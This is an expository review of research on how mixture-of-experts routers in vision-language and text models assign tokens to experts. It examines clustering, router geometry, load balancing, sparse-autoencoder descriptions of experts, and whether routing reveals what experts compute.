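Marsili and colleagues also examined whether tokens about the same subject have similar hidden states, which the router scores to select experts. Clusters of similar hidden states make selective routing possible but don't guarantee it, because similar hidden states can go to different experts and dissimilar ones can go to the same expert. Suppose a layer has two experts, k = 1, and hidden states of two numbers, where expert 1's direction is (1, 0) and expert 2's is (0, 1). The hidden states (5, 1) and (9, 2) are far apart, yet both go to expert 1. The hidden states (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0) are almost identical, but the first goes to expert 1 and the second to expert 2.

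The main measure is nearest-neighbour purity. Marsili and colleagues labelled every token, found the tokens with the closest hidden states to each one, and computed the share of these neighbours with the same label. If four of a token's five nearest neighbours share its label, its purity is 0.8. They report the average over all tokens.

They labelled image tokens in three ways: by source dataset, average colour and position in the image. They labelled text tokens by dataset and part of speech. Each labelling had 12 categories of equal size, so meaningless labels would produce a purity of about 8%. For image tokens, purity was highest with dataset labels, well above colour and position. For text tokens, it was higher with parts of speech than with datasets. Both results held across layers in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL.

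Marsili and colleagues ran a second version with two datasets for each of three subjects: mathematics, medicine and remote sensing (satellite and aerial imagery). Subject was again the best label for images. For text, part of speech was only slightly better than subject, so the hidden states of text tokens carry information about both subject and grammar.

They also used t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together, to map the hidden states of 18,000 tokens in two dimensions. Image tokens formed tighter clusters by subject than text tokens did, and datasets on the same subject overlapped. The map includes the experts' router directions, most of which lie near the image tokens. This is hard to interpret because t-SNE uses distances, while the router uses dot products. An expert's direction can lie close to a group of tokens on the map even if the router doesn't send those tokens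 to that expert.

### Meaning or image style?

The purity test indicates that average colour and position explain the grouping of images less well than dataset does. It doesn't establish that the grouping reflects subject rather than low-level properties, as Marsili and colleagues argue, because datasets also differ in texture, contrast, sharpness and magnification, and in whether they contain photographs, scans or line drawings. A stained tissue sample and a geometry diagram differ in nearly all of these, so a model could separate them without using any knowledge of medicine or mathematics.

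The comparison is also biased towards dataset labels. All patches from one image share a dataset label, but their colours and positions vary. The definition of purity excludes only the token itself from its neighbours, so other patches of the same image can count as matches. Attention has also mixed information between those patches, which can make them more similar and so raise the purity for datasets. Dividing colour, which varies continuously, into 12 categories can lower its purity, because two almost identical shades can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and count as a mismatch.

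Grouping by subject doesn't solve the problem, since a neighbour from the same dataset still counts as a match. Overlap between datasets on the map is better evidence, but datasets on one subject often share a style too, as with the two remote-sensing collections, which both show the ground from above. A stricter purity test would ignore neighbours from the same dataset and check whether the rest still match by subject. Another test could vary style and subject independently, using photographs and drawings of both dogs and cars. The grouping follows meaning if a drawn dog's nearest neighbours are photographs of dogs, and style if they are drawings of cars.

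Marsili and colleagues did remove the differences between datasets in another experiment, which measured expert selection directly. They used only TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, with 100 images per class. The analysis had four steps:

1. An expert counts as active for an image if at least m of the image's patches select it. Marsili and colleagues used five values of m, from 3 to 16.
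2. For each class and layer, they kept the experts that were active in at least 60% of the images.
3. For each of the 19,900 possible pairs of classes, they divided the number of experts that both classes use by the number that at least one of them uses.
4. They subtracted the average overlap of the two classes with all other classes, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the overlaps across all pairs.

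For example, if one class uses experts 1 to 4 and another uses experts 3 to 6, they share two of six experts, an overlap of 0.33. If their average overlap with other classes is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the pair's score is 2.7.

Marsili and colleagues measured how closely the classes are related in meaning by their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of concepts. Classes that were farther apart tended to share fewer experts, with correlations of −0.38 in Qwen3-VL, −0.34 in Gemma 4 and −0.35 in Kimi-VL. Kimi-VL thus sorts objects by meaning about as much as the other models do, although most of its experts specialize little in either images or text.

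Semantic distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in Qwen3-VL and 12% in the other two models, based on the squared correlations. Related objects therefore have a real but moderate tendency to use the same experts. The correlation for Qwen3-VL is statistically significant, but the 19,900 pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because each class appears in 199 of them.

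Using a single dataset rules out differences between collections as the explanation, but not visual resemblance, because classes that are close in WordNet often look alike, as dog breeds do. To address this, Marsili and colleagues followed five related pairs layer by layer. All five shared more experts than unrelated pairs did, and several scored above 3 in the middle layers. Some of these pairs, such as two kinds of train, look similar, but Marsili and colleagues say that others, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers, look considerably different.

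They judged this difference by eye. Jellyfish and sea slugs both live in the sea, and cats and dogs both have fur, so their photographs may look more alike than the animals' shapes suggest. A direct test would measure the visual similarity of all 19,900 pairs and check whether distance in meaning still predicts shared experts when visual similarity is held constant. Until someone does this, −0.38 is best read as the combined effect of meaning and appearance.

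### Reading preferences from the router's weights

All these methods need data from a subject to find which experts the model uses for it. Marsili and colleagues also developed ExpertLens, which labels experts from the model's weights alone. They wanted a way to choose experts for fine-tuning on a subject without examples of it.

ExpertLens relies on the fact that an expert's router direction has the same number of entries as a hidden state. At the end of the network, the model turns a token's hidden state into a prediction by multiplying it by an output matrix U, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. ExpertLens applies the same matrix to the router direction:

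1. Take the router direction w of one expert in one layer.
2. Compute z = Uw, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how well it matches w.
3. Keep the ten tokens with the highest scores.
4. Ask a language model, here Qwen3-VL itself, whether each of the ten belongs to medicine, mathematics or remote sensing. A token can belong to several subjects or to none.
5. Divide the number of tokens that belong to a subject by ten. If the result is at least 0.9, the expert gets that subject as a label.

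An expert whose top ten is nine medical terms and a comma would count as a medical expert. The model learned U only for final hidden states, so the method assumes that directions in the middle of the network mean roughly the same as they do at the end.

The table shows how many of Qwen3-VL's experts received each label.

| Label | Experts in the whole model | Share of all experts | Experts in layer 18 | Share of the layer |
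|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,768 | 45% | 44 | 34% |
| Remote sensing | 1,290 | 21% | 34 | 27% |
| Medicine | 1,103 | 18% | 23 | 18% |

The sets overlap only slightly, so about three quarters of all experts have at least one of the three labels. That is surprisingly many for a general-purpose model, which also has to handle cooking, law, programming and other subjects. The labelling step is probably too generous. Its instructions tell the language model to accept digits, mathematical symbols and parts of words, so a "mathematics expert" may sometimes be an expert for numerals in any context. Marsili and colleagues list several doubtful decisions as a limitation of the method. The language model classified the fragments "ly" and "ness" as medical, and "/or" as medical in one case and as remote sensing in another.

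The number of labelled experts falls smoothly as the required score rises. Marsili and colleagues take this as a sign that their threshold of 0.9 is not critical. It also means the scores have no natural boundary between specialised experts and the rest.

To check the labels against actual routing, Marsili and colleagues ran six question-answering datasets through the model, two for each subject. For each dataset, they averaged the use of the layer 18 experts in each labelled group, giving every expert equal weight. The groups were generally most active on datasets that matched their labels, for both image and text tokens, though the mathematics group matched less well on text.

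This is a better test than naming a theme after looking at examples, because the labels were fixed before the model processed any of the data. But it tests groups of 23 to 44 experts, and a group can favour the right datasets on average even if many of its members have the wrong label. Marsili and colleagues show three individual experts whose top words match the images that activate them most, but they don't report how often the label is right for a single expert.

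They found broadly the same pattern in other layers, with varying strength. Their figure marks a layer as a match if at least one of a group's two most favoured datasets has the right subject. Because two of the six datasets have the right subject, a random ranking would produce a match 60% of the time, so the marks alone are weak evidence.

The image results are nonetheless the best evidence in this work that routing follows subject matter. The six datasets differ in style as well as subject, so style could explain why some experts receive mostly medical images. Style less easily explains why ExpertLens, which finds medical experts using only words, picks out a group that receives a disproportionate share of medical images. The router directions of these experts seem to match something that medical words and images have in common. The model could have learned this link from the typical look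 of scans and tissue samples, which often appear alongside medical words in training data. Testing the labels on medical images in an unusual style, such as hand-drawn anatomical sketches, would help show how far the link extends beyond that look.

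## Does routing follow meaning or the geometry of hidden states?

A router only computes dot products with hidden states, so routing always follows their geometry. Meaning can still influence routing, because a hidden state carries information about what a word or image patch means in context. It is an open question whether this influence is clear enough to pass the description test, which requires a stated rule for an expert to predict which new tokens it will receive. ExpertLens labels predicted this moderately well for groups of experts in Qwen3-VL, but the evidence for single experts was limited.

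Most of the stricter tests use text-only language models. The mathematical arguments behind them also apply to images, because a vision-language model's router scores image tokens the same way it scores text tokens. The measurements, such as how many experts different subjects share, may not hold for images.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router is linear. Take two tokens with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, and let P be the router's matrix, with one row for each expert. The tokens' scores differ by P(hᵢ − hⱼ), so

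‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of a vector and ‖P‖ is the most by which the router can stretch any vector. Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state therefore get nearly the same scores.

Their first proposition refines this bound by considering which hidden states actually occur. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the r main directions of the hidden states in a dataset. Then

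‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The first term depends on how far apart the tokens are along the main directions and how strongly the router responds to those directions. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small if the main directions account for most of the variation. For trained models, the refined bound is only slightly tighter than the simple one.

Suppose a layer sends each token to one of three experts, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Then ‖P‖ is √3, or about 1.73. The table compares three tokens with token A.

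| Token | Hidden state | Scores of experts 1, 2 and 3 | Selected expert | Distance from A | Bound on score difference | Actual score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.0, 0.5, −2.5 | 1 | – | – | – |
| B | (2.2, 0.4) | 2.2, 0.4, −2.6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| C | (6.0, 1.5) | 6.0, 1.5, −7.5 | 1 | 4.12 | 7.14 | 6.48 |
| D | (−2.0, 3.0) | −2.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 2 | 4.72 | 8.17 | 4.95 |

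The bound guarantees that token B goes to expert 1. For token A, expert 1 leads by 1.5, and no score can change by more than 0.39 between A and B, so the lead can't disappear. The bound gives no such guarantee for tokens whose top scores are nearly tied. C and D are both far from A, but only C goes to the same expert as A.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same pattern in the middle layers of five text models. Pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but pairs with dissimilar hidden states could have similar or very different scores. In their abstract, they call similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their argument and data support only "sufficient".

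A token's sixth-ranked expert is also much less stable than its top-ranked one. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, most tokens still had the same top-ranked expert, but more than 40% had a different sixth-ranked expert.

### What balancing hides from the router

The second proposition describes how a balancing penalty changes which directions affect routing. It writes each hidden state as

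hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the part that all tokens share and ξᵢ is the part specific to one token, which averages out to zero. If the router's scores are small, any preference it has for particular experts because of μ makes average usage uneven. A router that minimises the penalty must therefore satisfy

Pμ ≈ (c, c, …, c)

so that μ adds the same number c to every expert's score. This changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the ranking, and the shared part has no effect on routing.

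In the three-expert example, suppose every hidden state includes the vector (2, 0). This vector adds 2 to expert 1's score and subtracts 2 from expert 3's, so expert 1 gets too many tokens. The penalty changes the router's directions until (2, 0) shifts all three scores equally.

The proof assumes that the router learns only to balance. Real routers also learn to improve prediction, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect them to weaken shared directions without removing them. OpenAI's text model gpt-oss-20b, trained with a balancing penalty, fits this expectation. Its tokens' hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's outputs do not from layer 11 onwards.

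Two models without the penalty, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, show no such suppression. However, their developers also used a different training algorithm, and the hidden states in Trinity Mini don't become more alike with depth. The comparison therefore can't show that the penalty alone causes the suppression.

This result still allows experts in a vision-language model to favour one modality. The shared part μ averages what image tokens have in common and what text tokens have in common, weighted by their shares of the tokens, so opposite preferences like those Wu and colleagues measured can cancel out. If 95% of tokens come from images, the text part can shift an expert's score 19 times as far as the image part, in the opposite direction.

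The number of sequences over which training balances the experts also affects how much they specialize. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. They measured purity, the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts. When they balanced usage within each sequence, experts could be either pure or evenly used, but not both, because a sequence in one language had to spread over all the experts. Balancing over up to 64 sequences largely removed this conflict, and the choice of balancing method mattered much less. If a model lacks experts for particular subjects, the reason may be that training balanced usage over too few sequences.

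### Similar problems, different experts

At a coarse level, similar texts use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical texts and found that two texts used more similar experts when their average hidden states were more similar. Texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states, which would explain why subjects can appear to have their own experts.

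Individual problems are harder to recognise from routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured which experts three mixture-of-experts models used on solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. The solutions were written by 60 models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They compared these sets by calculating shared experts as a fraction of all those used, the same overlap measure that Marsili and colleagues used for image classes.

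Routing for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by only about 60%, roughly the same as for one model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was much higher when the same model solved the same problem repeatedly. The model that wrote a solution therefore seems to affect its routing about as much as the problem does.

The 60% overlap means little by itself, because two solutions that each used a random 75% of the experts would also overlap by 60%. The test also can't show whether routing distinguishes more distant subjects, because all the problems come from one mathematics competition.

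Routing during a prompt also fails to predict routing during the answer. In the text model Ling-mini, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of prompts, such as a request to explain a concept in plain language and a request to explain it in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. Once the model began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. They show only three pairs, so it is unclear how common each outcome is.

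This matters for images because, when a model answers questions about a picture, every image token is part of the prompt, so the model routes them all before it starts writing its answer.

The last layers of gpt-oss-20b show an extreme case. They used almost the same experts when the model read a difficult exam question as when it read a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged only as the model wrote its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that these layers already prepare the standard opening of the model's response, whatever the input. Removing the chat formatting reduced the similarity, which supports this explanation.

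### Experts used in every subject

Some experts seem to be used regardless of subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, call a small group of such experts a "standing committee". They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's probabilities at the last token, then averaged them within each domain.

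Wang, Xu and colleagues counted an expert as a candidate if it ranked among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains. They then dropped any candidate that another beat on both average rank and consistency of rank. The remaining experts formed the layer's committee.

| Text model | Routed experts per layer | k | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds 50% |
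|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 of 128 experts receive 67% of the routing weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that committees of experts consistently capture most of the routing, but their results show this in only 15 of 90 layers. The final step in selecting a committee leaves out some experts that rank in the top k in every domain, so the share that goes to all widely used experts is higher.

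Measuring only the last token may explain much of the concentration. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words whatever the subject, so their last tokens may have similar hidden states and therefore be routed to similar experts. Load balancing doesn't prevent this, because it evens out usage over all tokens, and the last tokens are a tiny fraction of them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. But across the 14 layers with results for both tests, only 8 of the 32 committee members from the exam reappeared. Routing is therefore concentrated on more than just exam questions, but which experts dominate depends heavily on the text.

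Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in a single layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's exam accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not systematically compare this with blocking random experts or equally busy ones outside the committee, so the drop shows that these experts matter for the answers, but not that they matter because they serve every domain.

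### Words with more than one meaning

A model can use the same experts for law and biology and still route a word differently depending on its sense. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six models. Two of them, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, also accept images, but the tests used only text.

The first test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in different senses, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the word in context and compared the experts it used. The second test kept the sentence and changed one word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which has a similar meaning, or "notable", which does not.

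They measured the overlap with a score that corrects for chance:

overlap = (o − k²/E) ÷ (k − k²/E)

Here o is the number of shared experts, and k²/E is the number two random selections would share on average. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so k²/E is 0.25. If two words share five experts, their overlap is (5 − 0.25) ÷ (8 − 0.25) = 0.61.

In all six models, words with the same or similar meanings shared more experts than words with different meanings, and both results were statistically significant. The difference tended to be largest in the middle layers, but it was only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. For DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight experts, a difference of 0.05 would be about 0.4 of an expert. Routing therefore responds to meaning, but the average difference is too small to be a reliable guide to the sense of a particular word.

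*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by only 14% at the first two routing steps tested and 33% at the third. This single example shows that routing can separate a word's senses, but not how often it does.

### Sparse autoencoders and RouterInterp

Subjects and word senses are categories that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for categories in the hidden states themselves. The method starts from the idea that a model represents more features than a hidden state has entries, so single entries respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts the hidden state x into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

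z = TOPₛ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and TOPₛ keeps the s largest values. Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². For gpt-oss-20b, this turns about 2,900 numbers into 131,072 features, with about 64 or 128 active for each token. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, and researchers identify that concept from the text that activates the feature most.

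Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used these features in *RouterInterp* to test what they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Each expert has to cover several narrow topics, as LIMoE's experts do, and the hypothesis is that these topics are largely unrelated. If experts specialised by domain instead, one might cover anatomy, diseases and surgery.

They give two reasons to expect unrelated topics to share an expert. Topics that rarely occur together interfere little when they share one, and load balancing over small batches spreads each subject's tokens across many experts.

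To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served one domain, its features would fall into a single cluster, while random features would fall into an average of about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. The experts' features are therefore more coherent than random features, but the experts are far from specialists in one domain. One expert handled both medical conditions and electronic components.

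RouterInterp turns such a mixture into a written description:

1. For each expert, estimate how much each active feature helps it reach the top k. The estimate uses the gap between the expert's score and the score it has to beat.
2. Keep the 45 features that contribute most when the router selects the expert, compared with when it doesn't. Each feature can belong to only one expert.
3. For each feature, collect passages where it is active and the router selects the expert, and others where it is active but the router selects different experts.
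4. Have a language model compare the passages and describe when the router selects the expert.

In the description test, a second language model receives a description of each expert and 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to that expert, and flags the passages that match the description. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged passages that contain the expert's tokens with the share of the 15 that it flags.

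| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of each expert's most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description from passages where the expert has the strongest effect | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The reported improvement of about 65% on gpt-oss-20b is a relative increase, from 0.299 to 0.492. Token lists do little better than flagging every passage, so labels based on an expert's typical words describe it poorly. RouterInterp's labels are clearly better but still unreliable. On average, they flag roughly 10 of the 15 correct passages and about 11 incorrect ones.

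Part of the error comes from putting the features into words. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier given the features themselves predicted expert selection with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for token frequencies. With only the strongest feature for each token, the score fell to 0.19, which suggests that routing depends on many features at once. Results also depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden states. In layer 16, where reconstruction was worst, the classifier scored only 0.44.

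Herbst, Wermter and Lee are more optimistic about single experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Their descriptions of most experts scored above 0.8, according to Lasy and colleagues, who used the same method for the third row of the table and got much lower scores.

The tests differ in ways that explain at least part of the gap. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of matching and non-matching passages, so labeling every passage a match would score 0.67. They also accepted looser matches and drew their test passages from those that activated an expert most strongly. As with the pictures of image patches, the strongest examples may not represent everything an expert receives.

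RouterInterp could in principle test labels such as "eyes" for image experts, but it would need descriptions of visual features and autoencoders trained on image tokens.

### A coarse summary of the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states. This is true of a complete explanation, but a partial one can still be useful. In the RouterInterp results, features found in the hidden states predict much of the routing, even though no one fully understands those states. Routing is also a privacy risk, because expert selections leak information about users' queries in security research that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite.

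A single routing decision nonetheless captures little of the information in the hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, the router selects 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15 bits. The hidden state contains about 2,900 numbers.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, separate what the router can read from what it can't. They split each hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

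h = h_visible + h_blind, with P h_blind = 0

The visible part lies in the space spanned by the experts' directions, so it has at most as many dimensions as there are experts. In gpt-oss-20b, that is at most 32 of about 2,900 dimensions. Changing the blind part does not affect which experts the current layer selects.

In six text models, Ye and colleagues found that information about a token's language, identity and position was mainly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This may be why earlier researchers found only weak links between these properties and routing. The visible part also changed substantially between layers. It predicted the top expert with about 99% accuracy in its own layer but only about 35% in the next.

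Successive routers read different parts of the hidden state, so a token's path through several layers can be more informative than its routing at any single layer. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in several languages.

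To check where this structure comes from, they clustered the visible and blind parts separately across the same layers. Samples of ten tokens from a cluster contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average for the visible part, but only 1.1 for the blind part. The blind clusters were mostly repetitions of one token, while the visible clusters grouped different tokens with similar functions.

Some of the coherence is unsurprising. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share one probably already have very similar hidden states. The examples are also all text, and image patches with the same path might share a texture instead of a concept. Tokens that share a path aren't necessarily processed identically either, because each expert receives the whole hidden state, including the part that doesn't affect routing.

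## Does routing reveal what an expert computes?

A routing record lists the inputs that an expert received but not what it did with them. Researchers who have looked inside experts find that an expert's inputs only partly indicate its function. An expert that seems to handle animals may respond mainly to texture, and another may produce very narrow outputs from ordinary-looking inputs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that process only images or only text.

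### Forcing every image through every expert

Neuroscientists often characterise a brain region by finding the images that excite it most. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) applied this method to experts. They trained small convolutional networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts. Convolutional networks are an older type of image model that applies the same filters across the whole picture. After some shared layers, a router sends the whole image, rather than separate patches, to two experts (k = 2). Each expert has several more layers and outputs a short vector.

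The models learned from 100,000 small images without labels or captions, so no language influenced the experts. Training rewarded similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.

The experts seemed to specialise in kinds of object when judged by routing alone. On 8,000 test images, individual experts tended to receive mainly animals or mainly inanimate objects. The images with the highest router scores for an expert often belonged to a single class, such as trucks or birds.

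Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the router, passed every image through every expert, and ranked the images for each expert by the length of its output vector. One expert responded most strongly to deer. They repeated the test with THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and found that this expert responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed texture, which the deer pictures also had.

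To compare routing and response more systematically, they used 66 dimensions that other researchers had derived from about 4.7 million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. They used these dimensions to predict each expert's router score and response strength for one image of each kind of object. The table shows the results for the four-expert model, where r² is the share of variation that the dimensions explain in held-out images.

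| Expert | r², router score | Strongest dimensions, router score | r², response | Strongest dimensions, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | furnishings, electronics, metallic | 0.14 | electronics, black, transport |
| 1 | 0.53 | animals, powdery or earthy, food | 0.13 | fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals |
| 2 | 0.54 | furnishings, transport, electronics | 0.20 | transport, long and thin, electronics |
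| 3 | 0.42 | animals, food, body parts | 0.14 | animals, body parts, flying or sky |

The dimensions explain about half of the variation in router scores but at most a fifth of the variation in response strength. Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that routing alone systematically mischaracterises what experts encode. For example, the router favours expert 1 for animals, but the expert responds most to fine patterns. For experts 2 and 3, however, two of the three strongest dimensions are the same in both columns, so routing is a rough guide to what they respond to.

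Response strength is also a limited measure of what an expert computes because it discards the direction of the output vector. An expert could produce vectors of equal length for deer and trucks that point in different directions. Forcing images through every expert also produces responses that never occur in normal use, because the router would have sent some of those images to other experts.

In another test, Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained simple classifiers on a single expert's whole output vector to tell pairs of classes apart. The outputs of all four experts separated animals from inanimate objects, but distinguished classes within each group less well. This pattern was very similar across experts, although they responded most strongly to different images. So even when one expert receives most of the animal images, the others can also represent animals.

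The division between animate and inanimate also recurred across training runs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained ten models of each size from different random starting points and grouped experts that represented the same images as similar. Two groups fitted best, one for animate, organic and irregularly textured images and the other for mostly artificial, geometric ones. They suspect that this division is the largest source of variation in natural images, so any network that learns to tell images apart would tend to find it, with or without experts. The training collection may also strengthen the division, because its labelled classes are six animals and four vehicles.

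### Router scores and the strength of a response

Tangtartharakul and Storrs found no linear relationship between an expert's router score for an image and the strength of its response. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) found a positive relationship in three text models, tested on the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. When a selected expert had a higher router score, the first step of its computation also produced larger values.

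They trace this to how the models learn. Like the router's score, which uses expert i's direction rᵢ, each neuron inside the expert (one entry of the vector between the feed-forward network's matrices) starts from a dot product with the hidden state x, using its own input weights wᵢₖ. The gradients that training uses to update rᵢ and wᵢₖ are

∇rᵢ = γᵢ x and ∇wᵢₖ = δᵢₖ x

where γᵢ and δᵢₖ are single numbers. Both updates lie along x, and without a balancing penalty, neither occurs if the router did not select the expert. The router direction and the expert's input weights therefore build up from the same tokens, and a new token that resembles those tokens tends both to score highly and to excite the expert.

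A balancing penalty weakens this link because it updates every expert's direction on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of 1 billion parameters that differed only in their balancing method. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router directions was 0.57 to 0.63 with a penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with a learned bias. (A value of 1 means that two directions are identical.)

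They also tested whether experts use the information that the router reads. Before an expert processed the hidden state, they removed the part that lies along that expert's router direction, while keeping the selected experts and their weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this increased the prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction taken from the same experts' weights.

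The results for text and image models may conflict because the two groups measured different things. Ahrac and colleagues measured the first step inside an expert, whereas Tangtartharakul and Storrs measured the output after several layers. The image router also has its own convolutional layer, so training doesn't update its final weights and the experts' weights along the same vector. The image test also included experts that the router had not selected, and Ahrac and colleagues found a weaker correlation for such experts in text models. Even where the correlation holds, a high router score predicts only that an expert will respond strongly, not which neurons will respond or what they will add to the hidden state.

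### Superposition, and why experts might reduce it

Individual neurons are often polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in French.

Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features and assigns them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two features are present together, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, but the first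 dimension responds to all three features.

Experts could reduce the need for this, because features in different experts don't compete for the same dimensions. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea in toy models that compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it:

x̂ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

In the mixture-of-experts versions, each expert had its own W and b. All the models had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and models with more experts packed in fewer.

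The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although models with more experts came closer to its accuracy. Superposition therefore helped the dense network. This result doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

Part of the trend may also come from the measure that Chaudhari and colleagues used:

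features per dimension = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here m is the number of dimensions in each expert, ‖Wᵉ‖² approximates the number of features that expert e represents, and pₑ is its average routing weight. If these weights sum to one, as their description implies, dividing by k lowers the result for models that use more experts at a time. Twenty experts with one dimension and one feature each would score 0.2 with k = 5, although the true ratio is 1. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts used k = 1, 2 and 5.

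The toy models also allow a direct comparison of routing with what each expert represents. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with ten experts, from random starting points. Of the 1,000 experts, 387 represented exactly one feature without superposition, and 461 represented none. For those 387 experts, the router chose the expert 67% of the time when its feature was the only one present. When other features were present too, it did so only 18% of the time, compared with about 10% across all inputs. The 18% figure is more relevant to real models, whose hidden states contain many features at once. The toy models also have no attention, and Chaudhari and colleagues are unsure whether their findings transfer to large models.

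### Single neurons in experts and dense layers

To test real models, researchers can use k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons are needed to detect a concept. The k in the name counts neurons, not experts, so the number of neurons is n here. Take the concept "inside a LaTeX fraction":

1. Collect tokens that are inside such fractions and tokens that are not.
2. For each neuron, compute the difference between its average activation on the two sets.
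3. Keep the n neurons with the largest differences.
4. Train a simple classifier on those neurons alone and measure its F1 score on new tokens.

If n = 1 is enough, a single neuron separates the concept from the other tokens in the test. That neuron could still respond to something the test didn't include, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that no available method can prove that a neuron is monosemantic.

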